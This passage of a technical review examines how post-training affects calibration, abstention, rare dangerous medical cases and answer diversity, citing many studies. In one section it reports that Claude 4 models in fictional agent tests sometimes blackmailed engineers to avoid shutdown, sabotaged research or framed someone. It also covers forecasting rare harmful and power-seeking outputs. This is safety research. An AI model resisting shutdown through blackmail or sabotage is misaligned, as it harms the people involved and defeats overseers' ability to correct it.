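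RLVR sharpens the model's output distribution even though its checker does not reward confident wording. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during GRPO training on mathematics. Accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and by the end of training it hardly varied between answers, even wrong ones.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can include the stated confidence in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and use the reward

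$$R=c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty in forecasting. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$p-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The model should therefore state a confidence of $q=p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ grows with $p$, the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right. On the 60% question, answering A with 100% confidence earns 0.2 on average, while answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.36.

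The logarithmic penalty used in pretraining can favor deliberately wrong answers. Giving A with 60% confidence would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues avoid this by using a bounded penalty.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with this reward, a method they called RLCR, and compared it with ordinary RLVR. They used training questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs to create uncertainty. They tested the models on six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

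| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, unfamiliar datasets | ECE, unfamiliar datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After ordinary RLVR, the model's ECE almost equals its error rate in both columns, as it would for a model with nearly 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration appears to improve on HotpotQA because more of its answers were right, which lowered ECE. On the unfamiliar datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

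The gains from RLCR carry over to unfamiliar questions only in part. An ECE of 0.21 is half the base model's but seven times the figure on HotpotQA. Training on mathematics gave a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 elsewhere. Adding a short round of SFT first brought the second figure down to 0.18 but cost seven points of accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence helped much less than changing the reward did. (RLCR cost under one point of accuracy on HotpotQA, though *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods reduced accuracy in its own tests.)

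The "unfamiliar" inputs here are a different set of English questions. Damani and colleagues didn't test dialects, other languages or groups of users. The reward may also give the model little incentive to learn about a small group. In the 90% example, changing the stated confidence from 90% for everyone to 92% for common cases and 52% for rare ones raises the average reward by only 0.0076, while raising accuracy by one percentage point everywhere would add about 0.018.

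### Languages, dialects and rare topics

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, compared calibration by language before and after SFT. They tuned three small open models on instruction data from high-resource languages (those with plenty of training text) and tested them on the same multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. Confidence rose even in languages missing from the tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, the model became more confident but no more accurate. The effect varied a lot between models. Averaged over the 42 languages, Gemma2-2B's ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.32 after tuning on one dataset, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 0.02 to 0.07. On a second benchmark, Mistral-7B's ECE fell slightly.

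According to Nakkiran and colleagues, SFT's loss should favour calibration, but their theory covers only data like the training data, and the Yoruba questions were unlike it. Label smoothing moves a little of each training target's probability from the actual token to all the others. It brought Gemma's ECE back down to 0.04 without any Yoruba examples and hardly changed its accuracy.

No study appears to have compared calibration between groups before and after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, or between dialects before and after any stage. Base models assign lower probability to AAE text, but that reflects uncertainty about the user's words, not about the answer. A calibration gap could appear even if post-training changed confidence in the same way for every group. Suppose a base model is calibrated in two languages and is right 80% of the time in one and 40% in the other. If post-training raises its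 confidence to 99% in both without changing its accuracy, it becomes overconfident by 19 points in the first language and 59 in the second.

Studies of finished models show the behavior users encounter, but not which training stage caused it. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) tested seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters on the same questions in English and 16 African languages. Token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. But accuracy in the African languages was half as high, and confidence predicts correctness poorly on hard questions in any language. When Grimbly kept only English questions hard enough to bring accuracy down to the African-language level, the gap in AUROC nearly vanished. When questions were instead matched by their difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the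 gap remained, but the African-language versions were still harder for the models. The data therefore can't show whether the models' confidence is less reliable in these languages or the questions are harder for them.

In African languages, the models' stated confidence was less well calibrated than their token probabilities, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.56 compared with 0.43. In English, the two had about the same ECE. Larger models didn't narrow the gap between English and African languages, because size raised accuracy much more in English.

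The problem also occurs in languages with plenty of training text. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that when GPT-4o worded an answer with strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin.

Models' confidence can also fail to match their accuracy on rare topics. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether products that models recommended were in the shop's catalogue. On Amazon data, 52.1% of a Mistral model's recommendations were in the catalogue for users whose target item was popular, compared with 28.2% for users whose target was obscure. For Claude, the share fell from 50.0% to 40.0%. Average stated confidence hardly changed. One reason may be that models tend to give higher confidence to popular wrong answers than to other wrong answers, as *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found.

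### Abstaining when unsure

An assistant could decline to answer, or refer the user to a person, when its confidence falls below a threshold. This usually raises average accuracy on the questions it answers, but Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that it can also widen the accuracy gaps between groups. They tested image and text classifiers on five datasets where a misleading shortcut works for most cases and fails for a few. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the shortcut is to rely on words such as "not". When the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst. On photos labelled by hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

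The explanation lies in how confidence is spread over right and wrong answers. Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the margins closest to zero. Here is an illustration in which each group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 1:

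| Accuracy when answering everything | Accuracy after abstaining | Share still answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 93% | 47% |
| 60% | 68% | 33% |
| 40% | 32% | 33% |

In the last group, most of the confident answers are wrong, so removing the doubtful ones lowers accuracy on the rest. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstaining helps a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and harms one that starts below it. Confident errors can arise as they do in one of their datasets, where a classifier meant to detect fluid around the lung in X-rays can learn to detect the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. The classifier can then miss the fluid in untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

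In Grimbly's results, current language models could answer on average only 7.6% of the questions in an African language if they had to keep their error rate as low as in English. They could have answered 50.8% if their confidence had ranked every right answer above every wrong one. Recalibration cut the expected calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05 but left the share of questions answered unchanged, because it lowered the confidence scores without changing their order. In the study of product recommendations, abstaining when stated confidence was low reduced the rate at which models recommended nonexistent products by a median of 0.02 percentage points.

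Jones and colleagues found that abstention worked better when they trained models to minimise the loss of the worst-served group. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstaining improved accuracy at similar rates for all of them. The training needs group labels, which developers could obtain for the language a user writes in, but not for whether a user takes a blood thinner if the user doesn't mention it.

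## Rare situations where a mistake is dangerous

The ability to abstain would matter most in cases such as a user reporting a sudden, violent headache and a stiff neck, where a wrong answer could kill the user. Because few people send such messages, a developer who watches only the average reward could make the answers to them much worse without noticing.

### How little the average moves

Suppose one request in 100,000 describes symptoms like these, and a change in training raises the share of dangerous answers from 1% to 50%. If a dangerous answer scores 0 and a good one scores 1, the average reward falls by 0.49/100,000, or about 0.000005. An assistant that handles a billion requests a day gets 10,000 such requests a day, so it now gives 5,000 dangerous answers instead of 100.

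Testing on a random sample of requests wouldn't reveal this drop. For an assistant that succeeds 90% of the time, the average over 100,000 prompts typically varies by about 0.001 from one sample to the next, about 200 times the size of the drop. If the change also raised the reward by 0.001 on one request in a hundred, the gain would be twice the loss, so the change could even look like an improvement.

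Penalising dangerous answers more heavily doesn't make the drop much easier to see. With a penalty of 1,000 points instead of 1, the average would fall by 0.005. But a sample of 100,000 prompts contains only one such message on average, so the result would depend mostly on whether that one answer was wrong.

Updates from common prompts also change the answers to these messages, and almost nothing in the average pushes back.

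### When concentration protects people

One of the main reasons developers concentrate probability is to make harmful answers unlikely. Suppose the reference model tells this user to call an ambulance 90% of the time and suggests a painkiller and a nap the other 10%, which would be 1,000 dangerous answers a day. If the reward model scores the ambulance answer 0.5 higher, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the dangerous answer about once in 1,300 replies, or seven or eight times a day. At β = 0.01 it practically never does, so the smaller β is safer in this case, where variety has no value.

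With the scores reversed, the same formula at β = 0.1 makes 94% of the answers dangerous. A reward model could plausibly reverse them, because most headaches are harmless and a calm reply about painkillers and rest is usually good. Strong optimisation is dangerous when it favours an answer that suits the common case but not a rare case that resembles it.

### Clinical cases that break the pattern

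Medicine offers good tests of this because a patient can look almost exactly like a typical case but need something different. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which in exam questions often leads to a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain, so a brain bleed is impossible. About half the questions offer the option of gathering more information.

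Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, scored between 48% and 52% and were overconfident. On a question about blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 suggested measuring it on the forehead with a special cuff that doesn't exist.

The questions are strange, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to meet such patients. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to 61 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Average accuracy was 37%, compared with 78% on questions from American medical licensing exams. That average includes many small models, so it is a poor guide to how well the best ones perform. The test is also noisy. Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points when the researchers shuffled the answer options, and by 2 points when they kept the order fixed.

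*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses more ordinary cases and a better design. It contains 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The second description in each pair repeats most of the first but replaces the findings that decide between two similar diseases, so the correct diagnosis changes. A model shows fixation if it diagnoses the first description correctly and then gives the same diagnosis for the second. The last two columns cover only the pairs where the model diagnosed the first description correctly.

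| Model | Original diagnosed correctly | Altered version also correct | Old diagnosis kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 27% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% |

The third column suggests that general ability didn't help, since GPT-5 got the altered version right about as often as the much weaker Qwen3-32B. Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to fixation, but the column doesn't really support this. GPT-5 kept the old diagnosis more often because Qwen's wrong answers were more likely to name some third disease, which is no better for the patient.

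The researchers also chose cases where the two leading diagnoses had nearly equal probability in the source data. A model might therefore fail because it can't identify the decisive symptom, rather than because it sticks to its first diagnosis. This explanation is less likely because the benchmark included an altered case only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that it pointed to the new disease. So these models could often confirm a diagnosis that they seldom reached themselves, although agreeing with a suggested answer is easier than finding it.

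Qwen3-32B also improved when the researchers used it within a procedure that lists the findings, looks up evidence for and against each candidate disease, and checks for expected symptoms that are missing. It then diagnosed 55% of the originals correctly and kept the old diagnosis in 38% of their altered versions. After the system had also stored lessons from training cases, the figures were 69% and 34%.

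For the man on warfarin, the prompt leaves out the decisive fact, so the assistant has to ask for it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports that newer models do better when they have to gather clinical information, but that performance reached a ceiling of 68%. It suggests that models learn mainly from cases that include all the relevant facts, and so get little practice at noticing what is missing.

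None of these studies isolates the effect of mode-seeking training, because all of them tested finished models. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to next-token prediction on familiar medical text, which would mean it starts in pretraining. The limited evidence on later training stages is indirect and mostly favourable. Warner and colleagues found that models with reasoning training usually beat their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts across their whole set of medical benchmarks, though they did worse in the Ministral family. The models in the table above date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

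### Good examples from the wrong setting

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure using only training examples that were acceptable in the context where they appeared. For example, a farmer may reasonably choose breeding animals by sex, but an employer may not choose staff that way. A scientist should keep research data so others can check the results, but an app shouldn't keep users' sensitive data without permission.

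The researchers trained four Llama and Qwen models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from the acceptable setting. They asked the models 1,000 similarly worded questions from the sensitive setting, and had another model judge whether each answer was misaligned, meaning that it conflicted with human values. On gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after. On privacy, it rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

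A third experiment, on physical safety, used factual descriptions of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs. Misaligned advice to people rose from about 7% to 18% in the Qwen models. In the Llama models, it started above 20% and rose by about six points.

These results show that a developer can't judge a model's safety by checking each training example separately. They are not evidence against mode-seeking objectives, because the training method was SFT, which is mass-covering and uses no reward. Bakman and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning. It might cause the same confusion, since it also updates shared weights, or it might cause less, since on-policy training tends to keep a model closer to its starting point.

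The damage was narrow, so it is hard to notice. On three broader alignment tests, the trained models gave misaligned answers at most 6.2% of the time, even when they failed often in the matching sensitive setting. Adding general safety data didn't reliably help, even with four times as much of it as the original training data. Fifty good examples from the sensitive setting brought privacy failures back to their original level. Putting a few such examples in the prompt worked nearly as well in most cases, but a general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed effects and sometimes made things worse.

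The models seem to have failed because they represented the two kinds of question similarly. Rewording the test questions reduced failure rates but left them well above their levels before training, so shared vocabulary explains only part of the effect. When the researchers suppressed the internal similarity during training, failures fell substantially in most settings, but the models learned the training examples somewhat less well.

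Real data mixes many subjects, which should dilute the effect, and the researchers built their test questions to provoke it. But they also found it in Dolly, a popular instruction dataset. They selected 391 harmless questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these were more willing to pick a social group to avoid when hiring than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

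### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't write enough examples for every sensitive setting, so they depend on training that carries over to settings they didn't anticipate. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this failed at Anthropic and what helped. In fictional tests where Claude 4 models worked as agents and learned that engineers were about to shut them down, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, which Kutasov and colleagues think was largely responsible. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

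Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None added | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
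| A larger version of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last dataset, a person faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it looks least like the tests. It matched the best result with a small fraction of the data, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles more closely, misbehaviour was 19%.

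Training a model directly on test-like dilemmas can stop the misbehavior seen in tests without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These experiments mostly used SFT, but they also bear on reward-based training. When the researchers used the reward model from RLHF to choose training examples, the results were worse than with another AI judge. They believe the reward model was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. Concentration is dangerous when the reward model has this fault, which appeared here in a setting that the earlier safety training had hardly covered.

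The other finding favours reinforcement learning. In a further experiment on smaller models, the researchers applied it after the other training, using tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. The earlier gains persisted and behaviour continued to improve. The models also improved faster on the dilemmas when some of the chat tasks included descriptions of tools, even though the models never needed to use them. Reinforcement learning can evidently make models safer in rare situations if the tasks are varied enough.

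A model's behavior in an unfamiliar situation depends on more than its safety data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could still end up with different values in new situations, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in Anthropic's tests of this kind, but Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which it would take catastrophic action on its own. They also don't know whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

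### Estimating failures too rare to observe

If a developer tests 1,000 random requests and sees no dangerous answer, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual 95% standard. At a billion requests a day, that would be three million failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to get more information from a small test. (This Jones is not the author of the study on abstention.)

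They replace the yes-or-no result for each prompt with its elicitation probability $p$, the chance that the model produces the unwanted behaviour if it answers that prompt once. A prompt that draws a refusal every time in a short test might still have a $p$ of one in a million. Small probabilities add up across prompts, since the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_i(1-p_i).$$

With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, this comes to 63%.

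Often a few prompts carry most of the risk, so the researchers look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for large $n$

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants. The researchers estimate them by fitting a straight line to the ten riskiest prompts in the test, after rescaling each probability as $-\log(-\log p)$.

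Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives the first two rows below. Between them, $-\log Q$ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. We get the remaining rows by assuming that it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in $n$.

| Number of prompts, $n$ | Level exceeded by one prompt in $n$ | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
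| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | forecast |

The researchers tried this on Claude models with prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the rescaled probabilities. The method also forecast power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions fairly well, in tests where system prompts gave the model different jobs and personalities.

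Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which a developer can calculate directly. Estimating the probability of the same harmful content in any wording requires sampling each prompt many times, which takes much more computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate such small probabilities, and its estimates could be used in the same forecasts.

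A factor of ten is a wide margin when it could mean either 100 or 1,000 people a day get a dangerous answer. The fit depends on only ten prompts, so an unlucky sample can shift it considerably. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in prompts, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests is a millionfold increase.

The forecast's most serious limit is that the test prompts must come from the same distribution as real prompts and be numerous enough to include its extremes. If one request in 100,000 describes a violent headache and a stiff neck, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of including one. Without one, the forecast would extrapolate from the riskiest ordinary requests, which might not show how the model handles these symptoms. A developer who thinks of the situation can write a few hundred such messages and test the model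 on them directly. A failure rate of 50% would be obvious after the first handful.

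## Changing the training target to keep less common answers

A developer wants the same good answer every time a message describes a sudden, violent headache and a stiff neck, but the question "What can I take for a headache?" has several good answers, and standard training may keep only one of them. Under the standard objective, an uncommon answer becomes more likely relative to a common one only if it scores higher. Several research groups have changed the objective so that its optimum keeps more of the good answers.

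### Giving every good answer the same probability

Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which GX-Chen and colleagues propose, changes only the rewards. The developer sets a threshold τ, and any answer that scores at least τ counts as good. The good answer that is most likely under the reference model becomes the anchor, $z$. Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary reward, while a good answer $y$ gets

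$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The rarer a good answer was, the larger its bonus. If we put this reward into the formula for the best policy, the answer's own starting probability cancels:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

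Every good answer therefore ends up exactly as likely as the anchor.

The reference model solves the maths problem by a common method 45% of the time and by an unusual one 3% of the time. Both methods earn a reward of 1, and β = 0.1. The common method is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. The unusual method's reward rises to 1 + 0.1 × log 15, or about 1.27. Before normalising, each method then has a weight of about 9,900, and all the wrong answers together have a weight of 0.52. Each method gets half the probability, whereas the standard optimum would split it 94 to 6.

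MARA adds only a couple of lines to a training program. Nobody can search every possible answer, so the program picks its anchor from the answers it has just sampled. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on chat prompts with Qwen3-1.7B, building on the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. They scored the results with a reward model not used in training and counted the distinct ideas in ten answers to the same prompt.

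| Training | Score from the second reward model | Distinct ideas | Variety of meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse-KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward-KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

According to its project page, MARA improves diversity with no loss in quality. The scores support the quality claim, but the evidence on diversity is weaker. Outputs didn't become more varied in meaning, and the reverse-KL version's gain in distinct ideas is about the size of the measurement error. In a drug-design task, MARA found about 4% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method, but they were no more varied in structure overall.

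MARA also ignores differences in quality above the threshold. In the earlier headache example with four replies, ibuprofen scored 0.8 and paracetamol with a warning about blood thinners scored 0.9. At β = 0.01, standard training gives the paracetamol reply 99.93% of the probability. With a threshold of 0.75, MARA would give each reply half, which is much worse for the man on warfarin. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would fix this case, but only because the reward model happened to score the safer reply higher.

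The optimum divides probability equally among individual good texts, not among ideas. Advice with a thousand good wordings therefore gets a hundred times as much probability as advice with ten.

### Matching the vote

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to reproduce the split among voters. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big].$$

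The average of $-\log\pi(y)$ is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The best policy is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}.$$

The formula no longer includes the reference model, so a 70–30 vote for a painkiller (answer A) over rest (answer B) produces a 70–30 policy, whatever the reference model preferred. This works only if the weight on the entropy term is exactly 1. At 0.1, B would almost disappear. Xiao and colleagues derived the term by solving a differential equation, and show that any regulariser that always makes the policy match the vote must have essentially this form. They also argue that stopping standard training early can't fully remove the bias, because the training target itself is biased.

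Without a reference model, nothing keeps gibberish unlikely. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens. Even if each meaningless string scored 50 points below a sensible answer, together they would get nearly all the probability. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the objective only to responses that resemble natural language.

They measured the KL divergence between the tuned model and the preferences implied by the reward model, where 0 is an exact match. Compared with standard RLHF, their method reduced the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, so both models still fell well short of a match. The measure also treats the reward model's preferences as correct. If developers train the reward model on majority votes, which exaggerate the majority's lead, a model that matched it exactly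 would reproduce the exaggeration.

### Setting the share of each viewpoint

Stance-distribution matching, from Dierking and colleagues, lets the developer choose the split. Let $p^\pi(s)$ be the probability that the policy's answer expresses viewpoint $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the share the developer wants. With their notation converted, the objective for one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p^\pi\|q),$$

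where λ sets how strongly the target counts. They prove that the best policy expresses each viewpoint with a probability proportional to

$$p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\lambda)}\;q(s)^{\lambda/(\beta+\lambda)},$$

which is a compromise between the standard RLHF result and the target. Within each viewpoint, the relative odds of different answers are the same as under RLHF, so the policy still prefers well-written answers for rest to badly written ones. Rewording also makes no difference, because a thousand wordings of one viewpoint share a single allotment.

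For the hundred headache sufferers, suppose the reference model splits evenly and the developer sets a target of 70–30. B's share then depends on λ:

| λ | B's share at β = 0.1 | B's share as β approaches 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (standard RLHF) | 0.02% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1 | 18% | 16% |
| 10 | 28% | 28% |

For any fixed λ above zero, stronger optimisation can't eliminate B completely, but a small λ protects it very little.

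During training, one AI judge decides whether a prompt raises the value in question, and another rates the stance of each answer from 1 to 7. The program keeps a running count of recent ratings across all relevant prompts. An answer earns a bonus if its stance has been less common than the target and a penalty if it has been more common.

Dierking and colleagues report two preliminary runs on a Llama 3 model, each with a reward on one cultural value and a target on another. In the first run, the share of default answers on the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, and the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, that share rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The improvement in the second run came mainly from fewer neutral answers. Many of its questions involved both values, so the reward and the target partly conflicted.

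Pooling the ratings across prompts avoids sampling each prompt hundreds of times, but it weakens the guarantee. A model could meet the overall target by recommending pills to everyone with a headache and rest to everyone with a backache, which wouldn't help someone with a headache who wanted to avoid pills. The researchers say pooling is arguably more natural because it doesn't require a model to change its stance each time someone repeats a question. They haven't yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

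### Dividing the reward by an answer's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, proposes inverse probability scaling. This method cancels the extra updates that common answers get, by replacing the reward $r(o)$ for an outcome $o$ with

$$\tilde r(o)=\frac{r(o)}{p(o)},$$

where $p(o)$ is how often the policy currently produces that outcome. Suppose seven of eight samples use the common method for a maths problem, one uses the unusual method, and all are correct. Each of the seven gets 8/7 and the eighth gets 8, so both methods receive the same total reward.

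For a simple policy with one adjustable score per outcome, training settles on probabilities proportional to each outcome's reward. Correct answers with equal rewards become equally likely, and wrong answers with a reward of 0 end up with a probability of 0.

On a grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability in one region, while the modified version covered all four. The modified version's distance from the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid with sixteen such regions, the modification reduced the distance only from 0.00052 to 0.00037. It also reduced collapse on reasoning and molecule-design tasks, with no loss of performance.

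Ordinary training stops updating the model once every remaining answer is equally good, because none then has a positive advantage. Sinha, Elango and Liu therefore go too far when they say that it inevitably collapses even when rewards tie. The problem is still real, because the answers can become very unequal in probability before the updates stop.

The method works better with a checker that returns 1 or 0 than with a reward model. With the headache scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, the policy would end up giving a joke about 8% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward also has no natural zero, since only the gaps between scores matter for predicting votes. If A scores 0.85 and B scores 0, B gets no probability. Adding 1 to both scores gives B 35%, and adding 10 gives it 48%, although the predicted votes stay the same. The program must also recognise when two answers are the same outcome, which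 is easy for grid squares but hard for medical advice.

### Rehearsing answers the model already knew

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, change the penalty instead of the reward. Before training, they sample eight answers to each prompt. Prompts that the model nearly always answers correctly go into a "mastered" set, and the rest go into an exploration set. Training then minimises

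$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\text{exploration set})+w\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{mastered}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The second uses stored correct answers from the reference model, so in practice it is SFT on the model's earlier outputs, weighted by $w$. A variant replaces the forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two distributions with their average.

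The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to write SQL, the standard language for querying databases, on the Bird dataset. They also tested it on Spider, another SQL dataset, and on mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Bird, one answer | Bird, 16 tries | Spider, one answer | Spider, 16 tries | Mathematics, several tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
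| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on Bird. Forward KL did clearly better on Spider and in mathematics, where it prevented most or all of the forgetting.

To test variety directly, Li, Zhou and colleagues prepared a model that used five styles to solve SQL problems, trained it further, and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in a single style. Forward KL preserved much more of the original mix.

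Preserving more variety can reduce accuracy. When the researchers applied both terms to every prompt, success within 16 tries on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model's rate, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. They recommend rehearsing only the prompts that the model answered correctly all eight times. Rehearsal can preserve only what the reference model already did, so it doesn't help a group if that model answered the group's prompts badly.

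### Matching a target within each batch

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, add a term to GRPO that compares the sampled answers to one prompt with one another. Each answer $i$ gets a target share

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},$$

where α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. The policy's own share $q_i$ comes from the same kind of formula, with the answer's average log-probability per token in place of $r_i/\alpha$. The new term penalises the average of $(p_i-q_i)^2$. Tied answers get equal targets, regardless of how likely they were under the reference model.

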